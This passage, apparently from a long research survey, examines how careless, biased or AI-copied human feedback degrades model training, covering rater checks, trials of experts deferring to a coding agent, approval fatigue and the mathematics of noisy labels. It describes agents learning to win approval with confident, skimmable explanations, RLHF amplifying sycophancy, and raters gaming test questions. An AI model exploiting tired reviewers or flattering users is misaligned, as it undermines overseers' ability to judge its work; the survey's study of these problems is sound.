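The filters look for erratic answers, but most careless participants answered much like everyone else, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat a single answer. Someone who always clicks "not harmful" agrees with the majority whenever that is the majority's answer, and so can look more reliable than a careful participant who sometimes disagrees. The filters are therefore worst at catching patterned errors, which also damage training more than erratic ones do.

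*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a statistical model that estimates which raters are careless while allowing for systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, the model could usually tell carelessness from group disagreement. It was less accurate when disagreement was very rare or very common, and it has little data to use when only a few people from a minority group rate an item.

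Ghafouri and colleagues' approach compares raters with themselves, so it is less likely to remove a dissenter with steady views. It could still remove a minority view if the people who hold it judge case by case, as the lenient raters in PluriHarms may do.

### Checking raters without an answer key

Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two ways for a buyer to check preference labels that have no official answers. In their model, a rater judges a comparison properly with probability $\eta$ and tosses a coin otherwise, so $\eta$ measures effort. Whichever check the company uses, the rater passes it on a given comparison with probability

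$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how informative the check is. A coin-tosser ($\eta = 0$) always passes half the time. If $c$ is close to 1, a fully careful rater nearly always passes. If $c$ is small, careful and careless raters look alike.

When an expert labels the same comparison, $c$ depends on how clear-cut the comparison is. Suppose a careful rater and the expert each have a 75% chance of choosing answer A. Then $c$ is 0.25, and the two agree only 62.5% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to tell good work from bad. Checking that many comparisons might take so much expert time that a company could have the experts do the rating instead.

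The alternative is to slip some comparisons into the batch twice and see whether the rater makes the same choice both times. This doesn't penalize differences of opinion, because the company compares each rater only with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add only $250 to the cost. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items between the two appearances of each.

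Consistency checks work well only if careful raters repeat their choices. Liu, Wang and colleagues simulate what a company gains from each check, and they assume that a careful rater repeats a choice 99% of the time, which makes $c$ equal to 0.98. If the ten people who repeated 68% of their choices after three days were all being careful, $c$ would be only 0.36, not far above the expert's value in the example. A shorter delay would raise $c$, but raters may then remember what they clicked.

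Consistency checks also miss careless raters who follow a rule, such as always picking the longer answer, because these raters make the same choice when they see the same pair again.

### When a bonus makes care worthwhile

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies another method, which mixes in test questions with known answers and pays a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. The company sets the pay and the pass mark, and raters then weigh the likely pay against the effort.

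Suppose a batch contains 60 comparisons, and reading them properly takes two hours longer than clicking at random. For a rater who values time at $15 an hour, care costs $30. Ten of the comparisons are test questions, which a careful rater answers correctly 95% of the time and a coin-tosser 50%. If the bonus $B$ requires nine correct answers, the careful rater earns it with a probability of 91.4% and the coin-tosser with a probability of 1.1%. Care beats coin-tossing when

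$$B \times (0.914 - 0.011) > 30$$

that is, when the bonus is more than about $33.

About one careful rater in twelve misses the bonus through bad luck when the pass mark is nine. If the company lowers the mark to seven and offers $40, a careful rater almost always gets the bonus, but someone who reads only 70% of the comparisons and guesses the rest still gets it 90% of the time. This shortcut saves $9 worth of effort and costs $3.80 in expected bonus, so a rater who weighs the two will take it. With the mark at nine, the same shortcut would cost almost $20 in expected bonus.

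On close calls the bonus has to be much larger. If an expert with a $c$ of 0.25 checks ten comparisons instead, someone who answers by coin toss has a 38% chance of reaching six, the most useful pass mark. The company would then have to offer about $95 to make careful work worthwhile.

The main theoretical result in both papers concerns this kind of shortcut. More test questions let the company measure effort more precisely, but they also let the rater aim more safely for a level just above the pass mark. The company's loss from not seeing effort directly therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ test questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$, if pay rises with every correct answer. Going from 25 to 100 test questions would cut the loss by 58% with a bonus and by 75% with pay per correct answer. These results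 assume that raters dislike uncertain pay. If raters cared only about average pay, a single test question with a large enough reward would be sufficient.

Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran a trial with 90 people on Prolific. Each person made nine comparisons, two of them test questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the test questions looked like all the others, while for the rest the test questions included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1". Among people with disguised test questions, those who got both right scored 92.2% on the other seven comparisons, and those who made a mistake scored 81.1%. The gap was smaller among people whose test questions included the instruction, at 90.3% against 83.3%.

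The disguised questions seem to have been better at identifying careful raters, although the 11-point gap amounts to less than one comparison out of seven. The trial can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered one. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to the close calls that make up much of real preference data.

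Raters can still game test questions. They can share the answers, which is easier when a company reuses a small set, so Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred questions. A good test question also needs an obvious answer, which may make it stand out in a batch of close comparisons. A saboteur could answer the obvious ones correctly and give bad answers to the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the comparisons where a reward model's prediction is most certain, and a rater who pastes everything into a chatbot will probably get those right.

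## Trials of whether reviewers judge an agent's work for themselves

A reviewer working with an agent hears the agent's opinion without asking, often before forming their own, whereas a rater who wants a chatbot's opinion of two answers has to ask for it. Two trials published in late 2026 tested how well people in the reviewer's position judge the work for themselves.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

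*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised test of the common assumption that when professionals use agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises the paper.

The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Each worked for about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from an invented farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advice service for farms, and the board would keep it only if it raised farms' productivity by roughly 3–4%. The analysts had to estimate the service's effect and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it.

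*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the five decisions they had to make on the way, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
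| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to back down if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's position was assigned.

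On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen that option about 50% of the time. A given option's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Among analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account whose title means "Professionals follow the agent without noticing". That was 53 points more than when the agent agreed, so few switched for other reasons.

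The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. The agent's support raised an option's share by 17 points, but if that support made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Its positions on the first four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory, and the four coin flips that set the agent's positions have sixteen possible combinations, with only about three analysts for each, so the 82% could change a good deal in another sample.

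Afterwards the analysts could correctly recall most of what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Those who left it out weren't necessarily being dishonest, since people who are asked why they chose a method usually talk about the method. But a company can't find out whether its reviewers think for themselves by asking them to write down their reasons, because these analysts would have given good ones.

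The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which left more room to choose an analysis that suited the data. That could matter for the 17-point result but can hardly explain a gap of 72 points. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistics but not the farming. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

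An agent may take sides even without a secret instruction to do so. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If analysts at a hundred firms defer to the same agent, their choices will tend to lean the same way, and a reader of their analyses may mistake this for independent agreement.

### Whether deferring was unreasonable

Both options were defensible, so no analyst made an error by siding with the agent. Someone with no strong view on how to weight farms loses little by taking a competent colleague's suggestion. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. An analyst persuaded by a good argument has formed a judgement, so the approval is substantive even though the argument came from the agent.

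The analysts usually chose whichever option the coin flip had assigned the agent to support. If they had compared the arguments for both options, the stronger one should have tended to win regardless of the coin flip, so it is harder to call this persuasion. According to KIberblick, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and on 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

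There was also a good reason to trust the agent with the rest of the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The coin flips determined only the agent's positions. Analysts were not randomly assigned to use an agent, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if even half of the gap is due to the agent, refusing its help would have been a worse mistake than relying on it too much.

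Trust earned on one kind of question carries over to another, but writing correct code doesn't show that an agent knows whether large farms should count for more than small ones. That depends on what the cooperative wants, and the analyst could have asked.

### Physicians with a failing assistant

The analysts' choices had no right answers, but medical questions often do, so researchers can count how many mistakes people accept. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, played 40 recordings of heartbeats to 48 participants, who classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then lowered its accuracy with each set of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

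Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the system was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, participants in the last block were correct exactly when they overruled the system, so they accepted 42% of its wrong answers.

Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the system's answer, and could then revise. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the system's answer first, although the researchers had expected cognitive forcing to help. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap could be chance. The trial is therefore not good evidence that answering first does harm, but it does show that the step is not a dependable protection.

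Participants' first answers, given before they saw the system's suggestion, did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so the participants had not become too tired to hear a murmur. In every block where the system performed poorly, these first answers were right more often than the final ones. Participants still became less confident in their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read about the 96% accuracy doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

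Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

Although the paper calls all the participants physicians, 18 were final-year medical students. Experience did not affect the results, but only 11 participants were fully experienced doctors. Real systems also tend to fail less abruptly than this one did. In the last block, the researchers paired each recording with a picture of a different heartbeat as an extra warning sign, which may itself have confused people. The system also offered only a classification, whereas an agent would have given reasons. Going by the analysts' experience, reasons might have made the system harder to overrule.

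An earlier study found that experience can help reviewers resist a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures dropped to 19.8% and 45.5%. The most experienced radiologists were still often misled, but they had more knowledge of their own to check the suggestion against. In the Anthropic trial, research experience did not reliably reduce deference, perhaps because expertise helps less when neither option is wrong, or because 50 people are too few to reveal a modest difference.

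### Approval fatigue

The participants in both trials made a limited number of decisions and knew they were in a study, while a programmer supervising a coding agent may have to approve file changes and commands all day. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what they and others call approval fatigue. The agent keeps asking for permission, most requests are harmless, and after a while the user stops paying close attention to them. Careful checks also delay a task the user wants finished.

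They connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. To review an agent's steps, a person has to keep track of its plan and know the subject well enough to spot a bad step. Both become harder if the agent does all the work.

This is a position paper, and only some of its claims are based on observation. Other researchers have observed experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if an agent's developers count approvals as successes in training, the agent will learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. They present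 this as a potential feedback loop and do not measure it. Neither trial tested fatigue, so the trials suggest that people defer even when they are fairly fresh.

The paper proposes changes to both software and working conditions. To reduce the number of requests, an organisation could specify in advance what the agent may do alone, have programs check whatever needs no judgement, and let the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting the changes together. It could also slow the reviewer down when the stakes are high, for example by offering several options instead of one to accept or reject, or by asking what assumption the approval rests on. Employers could add breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop productivity targets that punish careful checking.

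One proposal is that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. The heartbeat trial is evidence against relying on this, and so is the trial in which analysts who had taken a side gave it up. Recording a view first might work better if reviewers also hear the best case for each option, which Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest agents could provide. Neither trial tested the two together.

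Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring how people review. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, people may have stopped reading. An employer can also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing carefully. For example, a reviewer who knows about the timer can leave the window open while doing something else.

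### What an approval tells a trainer

Neither trial trained a model on people's responses, and neither did Dratsch and colleagues. But developers do train on approvals and related signals, such as whether users keep an agent's edits. A simple calculation suggests how much a tired reviewer's approval is worth.

Suppose 80% of an agent's actions are good, and the reviewer approves 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 800 are good and the reviewer approves 760 of them. Of the 200 bad actions, the reviewer approves 180. The chance that an approved action is good is then

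$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{760}{760 + 180} \approx 81\%$$

An action has an 80% chance of being good before the review and about an 81% chance after this reviewer approves it, so the trainer learns almost nothing from the approval. The reviewer rejects 60 actions, 40 good and 20 bad, so a rejected action has a 67% chance of being good. Here is how this reviewer compares with two others who see the same 1,000 actions.

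| Reviewer | Approves good actions | Approves bad actions | Chance an approved action is good | Chance a rejected action is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | No rejections |
| Tired | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Attentive | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

The tired and attentive reviewers treat good actions the same way. An approval is more informative the more often the reviewer rejects bad actions, and an overall approval rate of 94% doesn't show how often that happens.

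A trainer who gives the agent full reward for each of the tired reviewer's approvals will reward 180 bad actions along with the 760 good ones, so the trainer should give these approvals very little weight. A rejection is more informative, because this reviewer is twice as likely to reject a bad action as a good one. Still, two out of three rejected actions are good, so the trainer should have someone else check the rejected actions before penalising any, though this would find only 20 of the 200 bad actions.

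The radiologists' results suggest that the example of the tired reviewer is plausible. After the first ten mammograms, the supposed AI was right on 28 out of 40, or 70%. The following estimates assume that everyone who gave a wrong rating to a mammogram with a wrong suggestion was copying the suggestion. The least experienced readers agreed with about 80% of the suggestions, whether these were right or wrong, so a suggestion they agreed with still had a 70% chance of being right. A suggestion that the most experienced readers agreed with had a 78% chance. Both probabilities would be somewhat higher if some of the wrong ratings were the readers' own mistakes.

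Suppose tired reviewers approve 90% of bad actions and 95% of good ones. If 100 of them judged the same action independently, a trainer could tell from the number of approvals whether it was good about five times out of six. But reviewers who have all read the same confident explanation are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If that explanation raised the approval rate for bad actions to 98%, the agent would gain more approval by learning to sound confident than by correcting its mistakes. Hurried judges do sometimes reward persuasive errors, and this would let Mitchell and colleagues' feedback loop start.

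Another problem with the Anthropic trial is that a trainer can't tell from approvals what people would have chosen on their own. If analysts accept either option about equally often when the agent proposes it, their approval rates will show no preference, even if most analysts would have picked the same one unaided.

Recording people's views first could help here, even though it did not keep the physicians' final answers accurate. Whenever the system performed poorly, their first answers were more accurate than their final ones, so a hospital retraining the system on physicians' judgements would have done better to save the first answers and ignore the revisions.

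## What the mathematics says careless feedback does to a model

The contractor who rated at random thought it hardly mattered. Whether that is true depends on how many other raters do the same, and the coin-toss model from Liu, Wang and colleagues lets us calculate the effect. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons that raters don't look at, and suppose that careful raters pick the better answer 75% of the time. The other forms of performative feedback fit the same model if we replace the coin toss with another way of choosing an answer.

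### Coin flips

With coin flips, the better answer wins this share of the labels:

$$(1-p)\times 0.75 + p\times 0.5$$

If raters skip 60% of the comparisons and flip a coin instead, the better answer wins 60% of the time. It stays ahead for any skipped share $p$ below 1, because coin flips pick each answer equally often. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, even with the wrong gaps between their scores, the trained policy earns a higher true reward on average than the policy it started from.

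Getting the order right takes more labels, though. At $p = 0.6$ the better answer's lead over an even split shrinks from 25 points to 10, a factor of $1-p$. Chance fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}$$

which here is about six times as many. For a single pair settled by majority vote, the increase is slightly larger. Nine careful labels give the right winner 95% of the time, and it takes about 65 labels to do as well when 60% of them are coin flips.

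At $p = 0.9$ the developer needs a hundred times as many labels, and if nobody looks at what they are labeling, no number of labels is enough. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests that last case with a reward model trained entirely on random labels. The model scored 53% and 45% on two benchmarks where guessing scores about 50%.

Researchers usually report a flip rate $e$, the share of labels that are the reverse of what a careful rater would have chosen. A coin toss matches the careful choice half the time, so a flip rate of $e$ has the same effect as a coin-flip share of $2e$. If a careful rater picks the better answer with probability $q$, then

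$$(1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = (1-2e)\,q + 2e\times\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Raters who skip 60% of comparisons and answer them at random get about half of those wrong, which gives a flip rate of 30%. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate, e, and derive that it needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. If the 19–37% error rates that Gao and colleagues list for human raters were all random, they would multiply the labels needed by between 2.6 and 15. Some of that error is honest disagreement, so the increase from carelessness alone is probably smaller.

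*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit, although the paper's theory predicts this only when there are more comparisons.

### A shared habit

Now suppose that raters who don't look pick the longer answer nine times in ten. When the worse answer is the longer one, the better answer wins only

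$$0.4\times 0.75 + 0.6\times 0.1 = 36\%$$

of the labels. The ranking reverses once $p$ passes about 38%, and more data does not help. With nine labels the worse answer wins the vote 81% of the time, and with 65 labels it wins 99% of the time.

With this habit, the better answer wins 84% of the labels when it is longer and 36% when it is shorter. If it is longer in half of all pairs, it wins 60% on average, the same as with coin flips. The two datasets therefore have the same error rate, but training on them would produce quite different models. A Bradley–Terry reward with one term for quality and one for length fits the 84% and 36% win rates if being better adds 0.54 points and being longer adds 1.12.

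A habit does much less harm when it has nothing to do with the content. If the software shuffles the sides, a rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer is in effect choosing at random. Nishimori and colleagues prove more generally that errors leaning towards one side have the same effect as evenly spread errors at the same average rate, as long as raters err less than half the time in each direction. One of their own examples doesn't meet that condition, because a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's is wrong every time the GPT-3.5 answer is better.

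Ghafouri and colleagues found leniency among inconsistent raters. If carelessness explains that leniency, the leniency is also a systematic error, and more ratings of the same kind would not remove it.

### Sabotage and discarded labels

If a share $s$ of raters deliberately reverse their judgement, the better answer wins

$$(1-s)\times 0.75 + s\times 0.25 = 0.75 - 0.5\,s$$

If a fraction $p$ of raters flip coins, the better answer's share is $0.75 - 0.25\,p$, so a saboteur does twice as much damage as a coin-flipper. Each saboteur cancels one careful rater, and the ranking reverses only when saboteurs are a majority. A single saboteur among 500 raters lowers the better answer's share from 75% to 74.9%. The contractor was right about the effect of one person, as long as few colleagues were doing the same.

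Unused labels have no influence, however good they are, but they do less damage than random ones. A developer who discards 60% of a batch of careful labels has to buy 2.5 times as many labels to compensate. If 60% of the batch is random instead, the developer has to buy about six times as many. Deleting the random labels would therefore help, if the developer could identify them.

### Many raters with one opinion

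When raters copy a chatbot, their labels reflect the chatbot's preferences. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a simple model in which each answer has 20 features and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them. The AI's reward uses the same weights plus a bias. A reward model trained on enough of the AI's labels would learn the AI's weights, including the bias. If the bias is as large as the person's weights, the person and the AI will typically rank about a quarter of all pairs of answers differently.

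Suppose raters judge 40% of comparisons carefully, picking the better answer 75% of the time, and paste the other 60% into the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict on a given pair. The better answer then gets 90% of the labels on pairs the chatbot judges correctly and 30% on pairs it gets wrong. Once more than a third of the labels are copied from the chatbot, the worse answer gets most of the labels on pairs the chatbot gets wrong.

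If the chatbot is right on 85% of pairs, 81% of labels will favour the better answer, up from 75% with careful raters alone. But careful raters err independently in this model, so enough of their labels would identify the better answer in every pair. The mixed labels would still pick the wrong answer in 15% of pairs, however many the developer buys.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number of raters. If the errors of any two of $n$ raters have a correlation of $r$, averaging their judgements reduces error only as much as averaging

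$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones would. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters count as about ten, and no number of raters can count as more than $1/r$, which is also ten. It takes only moderate copying to get there. If 32% of labels came from one chatbot and all other errors were independent, two raters would both have used it on the same pair about 10% of the time, which gives a correlation of about 0.1 if people and chatbot are equally accurate.

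Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of that gap. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges scoring chatbot answers, which would limit them to the equivalent of two independent votes or fewer.

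Asking the same model again adds even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula behind these figures strictly describes averages of standardised errors, and applies to raw errors only if every judge's errors vary by the same amount. It does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

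### From labels to behaviour

A reward model trained on enough labels learns the win rates in those labels, flips included, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. If the better answer wins 75% of the time, its odds are 3 to 1 and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a lead of $\ln 3$, or 1.10 points. If it wins 60% of the time, the lead is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 points.

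Training then multiplies the better answer's odds, relative to the worse one, by

$$e^{\text{reward gap}/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the drift penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, careful labels multiply the odds by 9 and the mixture with 60% coin flips by 2.25. A model that began by writing each answer equally often would write the better one 90% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second.

| Share of coin flips | Better answer wins | Labels needed | Reward gap | Odds multiplied by |
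|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1× | 1.10 | 9 |
| 30% | 67.5% | 2× | 0.73 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 6× | 0.41 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 52.5% | 100× | 0.10 | 1.2 |

The extra labels make the ranking reliable but do not widen the gap. Coin flips therefore weaken what the model learns even with unlimited data, and the effect is largest when careful raters clearly agree. If they all reject a dangerous answer, the gap can grow without limit as long as the labels are clean. When 60% of the labels are coin flips, the safe answer can win at most 70% of all labels, which caps the gap at 0.85 points.

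Wang and colleagues show how to undo the shrinkage when the flip rate is known. If $\rho$ is the odds in the noisy labels and $a = e/(1-e)$, the odds among careful raters are

$$\frac{\rho - a}{1 - a\rho}$$

For odds of 1.5 and a flip rate of 30%, this recovers the original odds of 3. A developer who guesses 35% would get odds of 5, and one who guesses 40% would conclude that careful raters never disagree. Wang and colleagues prove that guessing too high does no harm if careful raters never disagree. When they do disagree, guessing too high can make the correction turn a modest majority into unanimity.

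A developer could instead lower the drift penalty to about 0.18, so that the shrunken gap again multiplies the better answer's relative odds by roughly nine. But if the raters habitually pick longer answers, lowering the penalty does more harm when the worse answer is longer. In that case, training cuts the better answer's relative odds to 32% of their starting value with a penalty of 0.5, and to 4% with a penalty of 0.18.

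*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies this amplification for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Assuming unlimited labels, the paper pairs every agreeing answer with every correcting one, computes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, and averages the results. A little training makes the model more sycophantic if the average is positive and less sycophantic if it is negative.

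The average depends on how strong the preferences are as well as how common. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average is −0.08, so light training reduces sycophancy even though raters favor the agreeing answer in most pairings.

Coin flips can reverse this result. If 60% of the labels are coin flips, the two rates become 52.4% and 32%, and the average rises to +0.01. Each pairing still has the same winner, but the strong objection has shrunk more than the mild preferences, so light training now makes the model slightly more sycophantic. Careless labels can therefore preserve the ranking and still move a trait in the opposite direction from the one careful raters would have chosen.

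Shapira and colleagues also scored answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a false belief, answers that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

### Training on approvals

Reviewers usually approve or reject one piece of work at a time, without comparing two. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training on such yes-or-no rewards. What matters in their model is

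$$J = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad})$$

If $J$ is positive, good work gradually comes to dominate the model's output. If $J$ is zero, training favors neither good nor bad work, and if it is negative, bad work comes to dominate. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they used artificially corrupted rewards to train a small model to write Python code.

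The tired reviewer in the earlier example has a $J$ of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the attentive one has 0.75. For an agent that starts with 80% good actions, learning from the tired reviewer is at first about nine times slower. It would be fifteen times slower, but the training algorithm partly compensates by rescaling rewards within each group of attempts. Without a drift penalty, both reviewers eventually produce the same agent. With a penalty, the tired reviewer's weaker signal would probably leave the agent closer to where it started.

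Blind approval slows learning but cannot reverse it, because it approves good and bad actions equally. Persuasion can reverse learning, which happens when $J$ is negative. The confident explanation that got 98% of bad actions approved would lower $J$ to −0.03.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results assume that raters are equally careless on every prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Those prompts also take the longest to read. Suppose raters guess without reading on 20% of comparisons between short answers and 90% of those between long research reports, with equal numbers of each. A developer who went by the average, 55%, would buy about five times as many labels as careful raters would require. The short answers need only 1.6 times as many, but the reports, which are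 more like much of an agent's work, need 100 times as many.

Dividing work unevenly among raters also gives some individuals more influence. A saboteur who is one of 500 raters on a project may be one of only three who read Icelandic. On Icelandic prompts, that person does as much damage as replacing 67% of the ratings with coin flips would.

The results also assume enough data. If a dataset has only one label for each pair, errors cancel only if the reward model learns from many similar pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels instead. With 60% coin flips, two labels in five favour the worse answer, and a model that memorised every label would get those pairs wrong.

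Finally, the reward model has to be flexible enough to fit the labels. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate their 2010 theorem about models that classify examples by a weighted sum of features. For any flip rate between zero and one half, there is a dataset of three distinct points that such a model can learn to classify perfectly from clean labels. If labels are flipped at random at that rate, the weights that best fit them misclassify half the data, even with unlimited labels. The result covers the logistic loss, which is also used to fit Bradley–Terry rewards.

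*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) traces the failure to the weighted sum. On the same data, more flexible models such as decision trees recover the right answer at any flip rate below one half. A large neural network is far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, so this failure is less of a worry for reward models. The risk is greater when a developer keeps the network fixed and trains only a final layer, because that layer is a weighted sum.

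## Training experiments with degraded feedback

To find out how bad labels affect a model, researchers usually reverse some of the labels in a preference dataset and train on the result. Unlike an auditor, they then know exactly how many labels are wrong.

### Reversing labels at random

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested the effect of wrong preference labels on T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a conversation. T5-Large wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired them at random. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, which they had trained on people's preferences, chose the better answer in each pair. They treated these choices as correct, introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained T5-Large on the resulting labels with DPO. They then used the same reward model to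 measure how often the newly trained model's answers beat those of the version before DPO.

When the flip rate was below 0.3, raising it by 0.1 lowered the win rate by less than 10 percentage points. Above 0.4, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at a flip rate of 0.45, which is equivalent to raters tossing a coin on 90% of comparisons and judging the rest correctly. At 0.5, the labels contained no information, and training made the model worse.

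The dataset stayed the same size, so the steepening fits the earlier formula for random errors, in which the number of labels needed rises ever faster as the flip rate approaches one half. A developer whose raters slowly become more careless might therefore notice little for a long time and then see quality drop quickly.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error in preference labels. In some runs, they reversed labels regardless of the answers, as a bored rater might. In others, they made mistakes more likely the closer the two answers were in quality. In the rest, they added a random amount to each answer's score before comparing the two, to imitate a reward model that has misjudged people's preferences. When the same share of labels was reversed, all three did similar damage, and the researchers concluded that only the rate of error matters.

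That conclusion covers only errors without a consistent bias, because none of the three kinds of error favours any feature of an answer. Even the imitation of a faulty reward model uses random amounts that average out, whereas a real faulty model that overrates long answers does so every time. The experiment is good evidence about raters who are bored or find the comparison difficult, but it doesn't test raters who share a bias.

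Whether a repair worked also depended on the type of error. A stronger drift penalty did not help, and neither did more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Discarding pairs with similar scores helped when the mistakes were concentrated in close comparisons, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with labels reversed regardless of content, since those are as common in easy comparisons as in close ones. The filter also relied on the reward model that defined the right answers, and developers have no such model.

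### Changing how training responds to a label

More recent methods keep every label and change how strongly each one affects the model. Wang and colleagues build their correction for a known flip rate into the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the rater's choice minus the reward of the other answer. The ordinary loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\Delta)}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}$$

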